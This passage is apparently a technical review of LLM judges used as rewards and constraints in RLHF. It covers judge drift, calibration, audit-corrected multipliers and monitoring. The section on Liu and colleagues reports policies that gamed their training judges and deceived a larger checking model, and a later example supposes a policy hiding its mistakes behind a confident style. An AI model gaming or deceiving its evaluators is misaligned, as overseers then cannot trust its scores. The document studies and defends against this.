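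In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models trained specifically to judge. They split the models that wrote the answers into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained one judge on each group's answers and tested both judges on both groups' answers. Each test pair held one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model. The full design covered three base models, three training methods and a second dataset of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects.

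The table gives the changes in accuracy on the mathematics problems, in percentage points, for judges trained with DPO.

| Base model of the judge | New judge for old, newer answers | New judge for old, older answers | Old judge kept, newer answers for older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +7.0 | +0.2 | −5.5 |
| Ministral-8B | +4.3 | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| Mistral-24B | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.2 |

Retraining the judge improved its performance on newer answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points across all nine combinations of base model and training method. On older answers, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. For two of the three base models, training the old judge further on newer answers brought it within 0.7 points of a judge trained from scratch on those answers alone.

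### Why a floor depends on the level of the scores

Both audits measure how often a judge picks the better answer, but the dual update depends on the judge's average score. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are acceptable and a judge misclassifies ten. The measured pass rate is 80% if it accepts ten bad answers, 60% if it rejects ten good ones, and the correct 70% if it makes five mistakes of each kind. Its accuracy is 90% in all three cases. The shelf-life results therefore don't show whether replacing a judge would raise or lower a multiplier.

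Conversely, the level of a judge's ratings can shift while their ranking stays perfect. In a hypothetical example, a new version of the judge adds 0.3 to every rating.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Answer B | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Answer C | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Answer D | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Answer E | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Mean | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 7 − mean | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Change in λ, with η_λ = 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.05 |

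The answers and their order are unchanged, but the floor that was violated under the old judge now appears satisfied. From λ = 0.60, the old judge's scores would raise the multiplier to 0.70, while the new judge's would lower it to 0.55. If the policy did not react, λ would reach zero after 12 updates with the new judge. In a real run, the policy would shorten its answers as λ fell, and the loop would settle where the new judge's mean is 7, which is 6.7 on the old scale. Like any constant bias, this shift would not affect the policy step, so monitoring that step would not reveal the change.

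A shift of this size is realistic. Zhang and Yang found a shift between two versions of Qwen that would be roughly 0.3 points if ratings had a standard deviation of 1.

Rewriting the judge's instructions can move the score level much further. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, ChatGPT scored the same eight Gemini outputs under three versions of the judging prompt. The mean score was 0.0 out of 10 with the first version, 8.0 with the second and 10.0 with the third. With a floor of 7 and η_λ = 0.5, one dual update would add 3.5 to λ under the first prompt, subtract 0.5 under the second and 1.5 under the third.

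The sample is only eight outputs, and a format rule explains part of the jump, since the first prompt failed all eight for their structure and the others failed none. The case is still relevant because developers often regard prompt edits as harmless. The paper recommends keeping the judge and prompt versions fixed and never pooling scores from different versions. A multiplier driven by a moving average, as in Safe RLHF, would pool old and new scores for some time after each change.

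### A frozen judge and a changing policy

A developer can avoid version changes by freezing the judge, but its accuracy can still fall as the answers change. In the shelf-life study, judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones in all nine combinations, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Judges trained on newer answers were more accurate on newer than on older answers in eight of the nine combinations, which is evidence against the explanation that newer answers are simply harder to judge.

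A judge's accuracy can also depend on whether its training data included the question. Singh and colleagues compared new answers to questions from the judge's training data with new answers to unfamiliar questions. Accuracy was lower on the unfamiliar questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. A judge trained on the same prompts as the policy may therefore look more reliable during training than it will be on users' prompts. The answers came from different models, not from one policy trained against the judge, so the drops do not include any effect of a policy exploiting the judge.

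Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why collecting more of the original data would not keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes. No reward model can reproduce human preferences exactly, so fitting one means trading accuracy on some answers for accuracy on others. Training minimises the average error on answers from the starting policy, π_1. Once the policy has become π_i, different parameters would minimise the error on its answers. Even with unlimited comparisons from π_1, the reward model would still converge to the parameters that are best for π_1.

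Their remedy reuses the old comparisons and gives each one a weight:

w = [π_i(y_w) π_i(y_l)] / [π_1(y_w) π_1(y_l)]

y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. A comparison counts nine times as much if the current policy is three times as likely as the original to write each answer, and a ninth as much if it is a third as likely. The method needs no new labels, but large weights make the fit depend on a few comparisons. The error bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so doubling the largest weight requires four times as many comparisons for the same bound.

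The experiments used a separate, larger reward model in place of human judgement. On a summarisation task, averaged over three runs, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO training and 73.6% after training with two corrections of the reward model. Corrected training also beat PPO or GRPO in the five other combinations of model and task.

Much of this gain may come from moving the reference point of the KL penalty rather than from the weights. Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 9 into 1.002 and a weight of e^100 into 1.11. At each correction, they also move the reference point to the latest policy, which lets the policy change more. In a comparison with one run per method, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with the moving reference point 67.5%, and the full method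 71.7%. The moving reference point alone thus accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over ordinary PPO.

These runs used a fixed KL weight. For a constraint, the analysis implies that the judge's bias b can change during a run even if the judge is fixed, which moves the point H = 7 − b where the loop settles. The analysis does not show which way b would change. Periodic retraining would add another risk, because the reward model's training loss depends only on differences between scores. A retrained model could rank answers better and yet score them all half a point higher, so the developer would have to set the floor again after each retraining.

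### When good test results do not predict training results

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured the gap between judges' scores and those of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, throughout training. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its ratings from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a rating directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. Three policies then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, while gpt-oss-120b rated the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

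With direct judges, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training. The large model's ratings of the same policies rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall, but neither that nor a KL penalty prevented it.

The judges' scores on a fixed test set did not predict this. The table gives each judge's agreement with the large model in Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

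| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Large model's rating of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, direct | 87.8 | Low |
| 14 billion, direct, with rubrics from the large model | 89.7 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the large model | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the large model | 89.3 | High |

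The 4-billion-parameter judge had the lowest agreement in the table, but it was one of the two that produced highly rated policies. A developer who chose a judge by test score could easily have picked a worse one for training.

High ratings from the large model did not guarantee quality either. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies had learned to deceive that model as well. A second, stronger judge is therefore an incomplete check on the first, especially when the first learned from the second.

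These policies maximised the judge's score, whereas a policy under a floor gains little from points above it. A constrained run may therefore not exploit the judge as far or as soon. But the experiment shows that quality can fall while the score is well above 7, and the dual update would then hold λ at zero. A long spell below the floor would drive λ up and create conditions closer to those of the experiment.

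### Calibration on the policy's own answers

A judge is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. For a constraint on the share of correct answers, calibration is more relevant to the dual update than ranking accuracy is. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured calibration on 25,600 answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter policy during training. The task was mathematics, so they could check every answer against a known solution without using that solution in the reward.

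The first judge was a language model with 27 billion parameters, trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option. Its probabilities were adjusted with two numbers fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models, and the judge was then frozen. A second judge used the same language model and the same adjustment, but took its probabilities from the model's ordinary next-word predictions.

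The usual summary is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by predicted probability and averages the size of the gap between the mean prediction and the share correct in each bin. The error was 0.074 for the first judge and 0.141 for the second. Because this measure ignores the sign of each gap, it does not show whether a multiplier would be too high or too low. Agnihotri and Kapoor also report the signed difference between average reward and actual accuracy, which stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for the first judge over all 100 training steps and between −0.09 and −0.13 for the second.

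A stable negative error would be fairly harmless under a floor, because the true share of correct answers would settle about 0.05 above the required level. But the error changed sign when the researchers trained only on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved at most three times in eight. The first judge's mean probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. It still ranked answers well, scoring a correct answer above an incorrect one 89% of the time.

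The signed error thus moved from about −0.05 to +0.11 although the judge did not change. If these errors also applied at a floor of 50% correct, the true share would settle at 55% on the full set of problems and at 39% on the hard ones. Raising the difficulty of the prompts during training could cause such a change, and the multiplier would keep responding to the judge's estimate without correcting for the new error.

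The adjustment also transferred unevenly between subjects. On fixed answers, the first judge's calibration error was 0.048 for mathematics, where the researchers fitted the adjustment, and 0.142 for code. For the second judge, the same procedure raised the error on instruction-following tasks from 0.199 to 0.300. Such errors can cancel in a single average over mixed prompts when they have opposite signs.

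The researchers did only one training run with each reward, and they work for the company that built the judge. Correctness in mathematics is also easier to define than helpfulness. Han's runs, which did use a multiplier, give some independent support because the frozen scorer's error on harm also changed during training.

### Judge and policy in joint training

Some methods update the judge together with the policy so that the judge keeps up with new answers. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, do this without new human labels. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model, called the anchor, which predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt. Each training step has four parts:

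1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. Answers well above the anchor count as good and answers well below it as bad. The method ignores those in between.
3. An update raises the scores of good answers relative to the anchor and lowers those of bad answers. The anchor then moves towards the new group average.
4. The updated reward model scores the answers again, and the policy trains on the new scores.

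Training the reward model jointly with the policy raised its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. With the policy frozen, accuracy reached only 76.5%, so answers from an improving policy were more useful for training the reward model. Replacing the learned anchor with the plain average of each group's scores lowered accuracy to 68.6%. Joint training can therefore damage a judge quickly, and a developer who monitors only the judge's scores might not notice.

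These results measure ranking, and the loss does not fix the level of the scores. Adding the same number to every score and to the anchor changes neither the reward model's loss nor the anchor's, so a score of 7 may not mean the same thing from one step to the next. The update also pushes the scores of good and bad answers apart, which would tend to raise the sensitivity c in the loop and so reduce its damping. Because the reward model supplies its own labels, it may label padded answers good and score them even higher if it already overrates them. Wang and colleagues did not measure the mean score on fixed answers, so the size of any drift in level is unknown.

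One of their comparisons suggests that it is safer to finish training the judge before training the policy. A policy trained jointly with the reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 53.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended instructions. A new policy trained afterwards with the finished reward model reached 54.2%, and one trained by ordinary GRPO with the original reward model reached 51.7%. If this holds more generally, a developer could improve the judge first, freeze it, set the constraint's floor on the judge's final scale, and only then start constrained training. Distribution shift would remain, but the judge would no longer change while the multiplier is being adjusted.

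### Shared weights and evolving encoders

Joint training can even use one set of weights both to write answers and to judge them. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, tested a version of this on a 3-billion-parameter programming model. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, in two ways. The baseline learned only from whether its programs passed unit tests. The other model also trained its adapter to choose the better of two programs it had written and to repair those that failed.

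After five rounds, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.0024 for the baseline and 0.0822 for the shared adapter, about 34 times as much, even though the shared adapter had a stronger KL penalty. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems absent from training, the baseline solved 79.6% at the first attempt, the same as the original model, and the shared adapter solved 77.1%. One round later, the shared adapter reached its highest pass rate on the training problems, but its HumanEval score was still below the original model's.

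This experiment is evidence about drift in the policy, not in a judge, because unit tests supplied the reward throughout and its meaning never changed. Repairing programs had a weight of 1 and comparing them only 0.05, so the experiment provides little evidence about judging. It also had one run per method.

If such a model judged its own answers, each policy step would also change the judge. Raising the multiplier λ could then satisfy the floor by making the judge more lenient instead of making the answers more helpful. Scoring with a frozen copy of the model would keep the judge from changing with the policy.

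Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares frozen and evolving encoders. The method adds a bonus to the ordinary reward. A small network computes this bonus from an encoder's numerical representation of the prompt and answer. The encoder can be either a frozen copy of the starting model or the policy in training. If the small network's output changes by at most L per unit of change in its input, a representation that drifts by a distance D can change the bonus for the same text by up to L × D, where D is zero for a frozen encoder.

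Over 1,000 training steps, the bonus had a variance of 0.002 (a standard deviation of about 0.04) with the frozen encoder and 0.087 (about 0.29) with the evolving one. With the frozen encoder, identical texts would always get the same bonus, so the remaining variance presumably comes from changes in the answers. The frozen version also won 90.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 87.1% for the evolving version.

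The bonus had a fixed weight of 0.3 in the reward and was not used in a constraint. Its variance doesn't show the direction or speed of the drift, so it can't be used to estimate the drift rate v, which determines how far a multiplier lags. The choice of encoder does matter for a constraint that sets a minimum similarity to a reference text. If the encoder is part of the policy, the measured similarity between two unchanged texts can change at every update, and the dual update would adjust the multiplier as if the answers had changed.

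### Measures of drift

The simplest measure that suits a floor is the average change in score when both judges rate the same n answers:

d = (1/n) Σ [J_new(x_i, y_i) − J_old(x_i, y_i)]

A positive d means that the new judge is more lenient. If the shift is the same for all answers, a floor of 7 on the new scale corresponds to 7 − d on the old one. Correlation is a poor substitute for d because its formula subtracts each judge's own mean, which cancels any constant shift. Three different changes of judge give these results on answers A to E.

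| Change from old judge to new | Average change d | Correlation | Krippendorff's alpha | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 added to every rating | +0.3 | 1 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Distances from the mean halved | 0 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Highest and lowest ratings swapped | 0 | −0.69 | −0.52 | −0.69 |

In the first row, the correlation is perfect even though the shift reverses the sign of the dual update. The shift does lower Krippendorff's alpha, but only to 0.93 out of 1, which would normally pass as excellent agreement. In the second row, the floor stays where it was for these answers, but the judge's response to any improvement is halved, which shows up in the slope of the new ratings against the old ones. In the third row, the mean is unchanged, but the policy step receives badly wrong rankings. A developer therefore needs the average change, the slope and some measure of ranking, because each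 of these faults fails to show up in at least one of them.

Scoring the same answers with both judges also means fewer answers are needed. Suppose the change in score has a standard deviation of 1 point across answers. With 100 answers, d then has a standard error of 0.1, and a shift of 0.3 is easy to detect. If each judge scored different answers, and scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same precision would require 800 answers per judge.

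The result also depends on which answers the judge scores. In the four averages at the start of this section, d is 0.3 on the earlier answers and 0.6 on the later ones, and the second figure applies to the policy in training. On a fixed archive of old answers, a frozen judge would show zero drift for the whole run, even if its scores for the policy's answers rose as their quality fell, as in the runs of Liu and colleagues.

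## Correcting the judge with audited samples and safety margins

A developer can measure how far a judge's average is from human ratings by asking people to rate a small random sample of the policy's latest answers. This audit gives the size and direction of the error, which the developer can subtract from the judge's average before each dual update. The judge still scores most of the answers because human ratings are too slow and expensive to replace it.

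### The corrected average

For any set of answers, the average human rating H equals the judge's average J minus the average gap between the two:

E[H] = E[J] − E[J − H]

The judge can score thousands of answers, so the first term is easy to estimate. The second term needs human ratings, but a few hundred may be enough if the gap varies less than the ratings do. If the judge scores n answers and people check its scores on m others, the estimate and its standard error are

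Ĥ = (mean of J over n answers) − (mean of J − H over m audited answers)

SE = √(s_J²/n + s_e²/m)

where s_J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and s_e that of the gap. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, analyse this estimator, called prediction-powered inference, for judges that answer yes or no. They show that it is unbiased for any n and m if both samples come from the same source, and that its variance has the same two parts.

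In a hypothetical example, the judge's mean score is 7.2 on 2,000 answers, and the floor is 7. On 200 audited answers, the judge overrates by 0.4 on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1.5. The corrected mean is 7.2 − 0.4 = 6.8. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the corrected mean is √(0.002 + 0.011), or about 0.115, and the one-sided 95% lower bound is 6.8 − 1.645 × 0.115 = 6.61.

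| Value used in the dual update | 7 − value | Change in λ, with η_λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean, 7.2 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| Corrected mean, 6.8 | 0.2 | +0.10 |
| Lower bound, 6.61 | 0.39 | +0.19 |

The multiplier should rise even though the raw score shows slack. The corresponding upper bound is 6.99, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

The 200 human ratings alone would be less precise, with a standard error of 0.14 if they also have a standard deviation of 2. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. The best weight here is about 0.65, which lowers the standard error to 0.10. If the judge were useless, the weight would fall to zero, leaving only the human ratings.

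*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) checked nine corrected significance tests in about 3.7 million simulated trials with biased and noisy judges, and the false positive rate stayed at the intended level. The paper still sets a minimum of 15 human ratings, because earlier work had found the correction unreliable with very few. A multiplier needs many more, since with 15 ratings the standard error in the invented case would be 0.39, almost twice the shortfall.

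### Uncorrected scores in the policy step

Subtracting the average error corrects the dual update but not the policy step, which still rewards whatever the judge overrates. In the earlier example, where 40% of every judged improvement is spurious, the true score settles 0.4 points below the floor without correction. If fresh audits correct the dual update, the true score settles at the floor, but λ settles at 1.67 instead of 1 and the judged score is 0.67 points above the floor. The policy meets the human standard partly by producing more of the features that the judge overrates.

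The correction fails completely if all the judged improvement is spurious. Raising λ then leaves the true score unchanged, so the shortfall persists and λ grows throughout training. If raising the judged score makes the answers worse, as in the runs where a larger model's ratings fell while the judge's rose, a higher λ increases the shortfall, which raises λ further. A developer who uses audits in the dual update therefore needs a cap on λ. If λ rises over several audits while the corrected score falls, the developer should stop training and replace or retrain the judge.

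### Calibration from an earlier policy

An audit describes the judge's errors on one policy's answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies what happens when evaluators reuse such a calibration for a different model. The analysis covers judges that mark each answer as acceptable or not. Let q₁ be the share of acceptable answers that the judge accepts, q₀ the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects, and A the true share of acceptable answers. The judge's pass rate is then

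p = A q₁ + (1 − A)(1 − q₀)

Solving for A gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of screening tests:

A = (p + q₀ − 1)/Q, where Q = q₁ + q₀ − 1

Q is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If q₁ and q₀ have changed by Δq₁ and Δq₀ since the audit, the estimate is wrong by

[A Δq₁ − (1 − A) Δq₀] / Q

where Q is the value from the old audit. A weak judge therefore magnifies any change.

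Fiedler tested this on biology questions with known answers. Mistral Large judged the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without seeing their final answers. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly, and the judge's raw pass rate for it was 70%. Correcting that rate with the calibration from Qwen's answers lowered it to 24%. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the shared calibration estimated that it was 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with human labels for each model correctly ranked Gemma higher but overestimated the difference at 15 points.

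Fiedler recommends checking whether Q differs between the two models before sharing a calibration, but passing this check doesn't guarantee that the shared calibration will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the difference in Q was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared calibration still produced a false difference of 9 points between two almost equally accurate models.

The policy changes during training, so an early calibration of the judge can become outdated. Suppose that an early audit finds q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.8, and that the policy then learns a confident style that hides its mistakes, so q₀ falls to 0.6. If 60% of the policy's answers are acceptable, the judge passes 70% of all its answers, and the old calibration corrects this to 71%. With a floor of 70%, the constraint appears to be satisfied even though the policy is 10 percentage points below the floor.

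Subtracting an average error can also be inaccurate because the error depends on the mix of good and bad answers. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.8 in both cases, the judge overstates the pass rate by 5 points when half the answers are acceptable and understates it by 4 points when 80% are. A developer who kept subtracting 5 points would estimate 71% when the true rate is 80%.

Two checkpoints of one policy usually resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do, so the error should start smaller. But a constrained policy trains against the judge, which neither Gemma nor Qwen had done. Fiedler's analysis excludes data that adapt to the measurement in this way.

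### How often to audit

The right interval depends on how fast the judge's average error changes. Suppose it moves by u points per update, and the developer can afford f human ratings per update, saved up for an audit every N updates. Sampling then contributes s_e²/(fN) to the mean squared error of the correction, and ageing contributes u²N²/3. The sum is smallest when

N³ = 3s_e²/(2fu²)

With s_e = 1.5, f = 2 and a hypothetical drift of u = 0.001, the best interval is about 119 updates, with 238 ratings in each audit. If the error drifted eight times as fast, the best interval would be about 30 updates, with 60 ratings. The developer can estimate u from the difference between successive audits. A correction can become outdated quickly. The error of Han's frozen scorer on harm changed substantially within an 80-step run.

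Using the same two ratings per update to correct each dual update separately would be worse. The estimate would have a standard error of 1.06 points, which with η_λ = 0.5 would move λ up or down by about 0.53 at each update. Independent errors partly cancel as they add up, but λ swings in the meantime. Clipping λ at zero also discards some of the downward moves, which leaves the average score above the floor.

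It is better to use the judge's batch mean for every update and hold the correction fixed between audits. Each new correction should be introduced gradually. In the slow loop described earlier, a sudden change of 0.1 in the measured score raised λ from 1.0 to about 2.0. An audit of 200 ratings has a standard error of about 0.11, so sampling noise alone could cause a swing of that size. Phasing in the correction over several hundred updates reduces the swing but leaves part of the old error in place for longer.

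### High-confidence constraints

A safety margin makes the constraint stricter than the true requirement, so that the requirement still holds if the estimate is somewhat wrong. In the quadratic model, a margin of 0.19 points raises the resting multiplier from 1 to 1.19 without changing the damping. The margin protects against a bias of up to 0.19 points but lowers the value of the main objective.

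Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set the margin by a statistical formula. Their method, HC-RLHF, modifies Safe RLHF in two stages. During training, a live multiplier enforces

mean cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where τ is the ceiling and

K = 4 t_B/√B + 2 t_s/√n_s

B is the batch size, n_s is the number of prompts held out for a final test, and t_B and t_s are quantiles of Student's t distribution for the chosen confidence level. The factors 4 and 2 are empirical choices that enlarge the margin, because training compares many versions of the policy on the same prompts and one could look safe by luck.

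In a hypothetical example with a batch size of 64, 4,000 held-out prompts and 90% confidence, K is 0.69. If costs have a standard deviation of 3, the average cost must stay about 2.1 below the ceiling. Nearly all of this margin comes from the batch size, so a batch of 256 would roughly halve it.

Penalising the standard deviation can make training push the safest answers towards a higher cost, because this reduces the spread. The penalty's slope with respect to one answer's cost is λ(1 + K(C − mean)/SD), which is negative for answers far enough below the mean. With K = 0.69, this affects answers whose cost is more than 1.45 standard deviations below the mean.

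In the second stage, the trained model answers the held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. The developer accepts the model only if

mean cost + t_s × SD/√n_s ≤ τ

and otherwise gets the result "No Solution Found". With the invented numbers, the margin in this test is only 0.06. (The algorithm as printed compares the costs with zero, which is correct only for τ = 0.) If the average is approximately normal, the chance of accepting a model that violates the ceiling is at most δ, which is 10% here. This does not mean that 90% of accepted models are safe. If nearly every candidate violated the ceiling slightly, most of the accepted ones could be violations too. A developer who fails the test and trains again also needs new held-out prompts, since repeated attempts on the same ones would eventually succeed by chance.

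HC-RLHF produced no violations in 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1. Zero violations in 30 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result only just supports the 10% limit. All 30 candidates passed the final test, so it never had to reject an unsafe model.

In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with ceilings of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five on a large held-out dataset, while Safe RLHF met only the first three. They ran each method only once per ceiling. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and preferred HC-RLHF on harmlessness in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF in 29%, with ties in the rest.

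The guarantee covers the learned cost, not harm as people would judge it. Adding held-out prompts tightens the bound around the cost model's average but doesn't reduce the cost model's bias. The ceiling also means less than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons, without safe/unsafe labels. The model's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and adding a constant to all the costs could turn a failed test into a pass. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts.

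Audits could extend the test to human judgement. With the floor of 7, the developer would accept the model only if the lower bound on the corrected mean were at least 7, which requires a corrected mean of about 7.19. The audit would have to use answers from the finished model.

### Detecting a changed judge

Fresh audits measure the judge's current error but don't show whether the judge or the policy has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchors, fixed answers with stored human ratings. The current judge rescores an anchor at regular intervals. Because the answers and ratings never change, only a change in the judge can alter the average gap between its scores and the ratings.

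A developer who repeatedly tests whether the gap has changed will eventually mistake chance variation for a change. Running an ordinary significance test after every new score gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Yitao Li instead uses a calculation that resembles betting, in which a gambler starts with 1 unit and, before each rescoring, bets that the gap has moved in a certain direction. If the judge has not changed, the gambler's expected capital does not grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Testing both directions on one rating scale doubles this threshold, so with α = 0.05 the alarm sounds at 40 units. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, however often the developer tests.

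The method detected an unannounced switch between two Gemini versions in 60 of 60 runs. The switch had raised scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.3 to 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 10. In a second test, a stricter judging prompt also set off the alarm for falling answer quality, and the method correctly attributed the alarm to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

These experiments tested monitoring, without a multiplier that reacts while the evidence builds up. If a shift of 0.3 points goes unnoticed for 20 dual updates at η_λ = 0.5, it moves λ by 3 unless the policy responds. It is safer to fix the judge's version and rescore all the anchors before a new version enters the dual update. Anchors also cannot reveal distribution shift, so fresh audits are still needed alongside them.

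### Resetting the multiplier

The SA-PD algorithm in *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) resets the multiplier to zero when the constraint function changes too much between rounds. It measures the change as the largest difference between the current and previous constraint functions over all possible decisions. The threshold for a reset is three times the recent average of this difference, plus a small constant. SA-PD also adapts the multiplier's step size to the rate of change.

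For K abrupt changes in T rounds, they state these bounds:

total violation: O(√(KT))

regret: O(√(KT) + K log T)

Regret is the extra loss compared with the best fixed decision that satisfies every version of the constraint. Quadrupling the number of constraint changes doubles the violation bound, and the average violation per round shrinks in proportion to √(K/T). The proof takes the rate within each stable period from earlier work on fixed constraints and does not derive it for SA-PD's step size.

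Language-model training does not meet the algorithm's assumptions. The losses and constraints must be convex in the decision, and a single decision must satisfy every version of the constraint with a margin. The algorithm must also observe the whole constraint function after each round, but a developer sees only scores for sampled answers. The detector gives no false alarms in stable periods when observations are exact, but the paper predicts an additional violation of order σ√T when they have noise of standard deviation σ.

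In a synthetic test with 20 changes in 10,000 rounds, SA-PD had a total violation of 123, compared with 340 for a fixed step size, but its loss was 8% higher. Removing the reset increased the violation by 38%, to about 170, so the reset accounts for roughly a fifth of the improvement. Most of the rest presumably comes from the adaptive step. In a test based on data from an electricity transformer, SA-PD detected all eight changes in capacity but reduced the violation by only 9%.

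Resetting λ to zero works poorly when the constraint is a floor on helpfulness. In the quadratic example with η = 0.001 and α = 0.1, resetting λ from its correct value of 1 to 0 lets the shortfall grow to about 0.09 points, and λ then overshoots to about 1.9. A reset makes more sense when a faulty judge has driven λ far from any useful value, such as to its cap. The developer can then restart λ from an estimate of its correct value.

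*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, a method for estimating λ. LARA minimises the same function D(λ) as one-shot dualisation, using a binary search and sampled answers to a small set of prompts. It then uses the resulting λ to choose among several answers from an unchanged model. With two 3-billion-parameter models, smaller values of λ violated the cost ceiling and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

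The paper's error bound for the estimated λ is too loose to set the sample size. Even if the KL weight and the limits on reward, cost and λ are all 1, one term in the bound needs about 240 million answers per prompt to fall to 0.1. The paper also suggests repeating the calculation on resampled prompts and using a high quantile of the results as a cautious value, but it does not analyse this.

### Replacing a judge mid-run

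A procedure for replacing the judge can combine these methods. Before the run, the developer collects human ratings for a set of anchors, and each later audit adds recent answers to the set. When a new judge arrives, the steps are:

1. **Pause training.** Save the policy, λ and the old judge.
2. **Rescore the anchors with both judges.** Compare the average change, the slope and the ranking. This needs no new human ratings, because the stored ones remain valid for any judge.
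3. **Re-estimate the threshold.** Calculate the new judge's average error on recently audited answers from the current policy, and add it to the floor. If the latest audit is out of date, carry out a new one first.
4. **Restart the multiplier.** Keep λ if only the level of the scores has changed. If the slope or ranking has changed, estimate λ again from scored samples. Clear any moving average or running sum that contains old scores.
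5. **Let the policy adjust, then audit again.** Hold λ fixed at first, resume the dual updates, and check the new judge on the policy's new answers.

In the invented case, the old judge overrated by 0.4, so a human floor of 7 corresponded to 7.4 on its scale, and the mean of 7.2 was 0.2 too low. Suppose the new judge overrates the same answers by 0.7 and gives a mean of 7.5. The threshold becomes 7.7, the shortfall is still 0.2, and the multiplier continues as before. If the threshold stayed at 7.4, the same answers would appear to have 0.1 of slack.

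Setting λ to its new solution does not by itself prevent a swing. If the new standard is truly stricter by 0.1 points, the policy still has to move to meet it, and λ keeps rising until it does. Holding λ fixed during this period avoids the overshoot, but in the quadratic example the policy needs about 700 updates to close half the gap.

None of the experiments discussed here tested the whole procedure in language-model training. Its parts have the following support.

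| Part | Closest test | Tested in language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Audited correction | Evaluation of finished models | No |
| Anchors | Monitoring of scored answers | No |
| New threshold from audits | None | No |
| Offline estimate of λ | One-shot dualisation, LARA | Yes, with a frozen judge |
| Restart of λ with a new judge | Safe RLHF, between rounds | Yes, without a comparison |
| Automatic detection and reset | Synthetic, electricity and traffic tasks | No |
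| High-confidence margin and final test | HC-RLHF | Yes, with a frozen cost model |

Safe RLHF comes closest to replacing the judge while the multiplier λ is still being updated, but Dai and colleagues set λ by hand at each restart and never compared this with carrying over its previous value.
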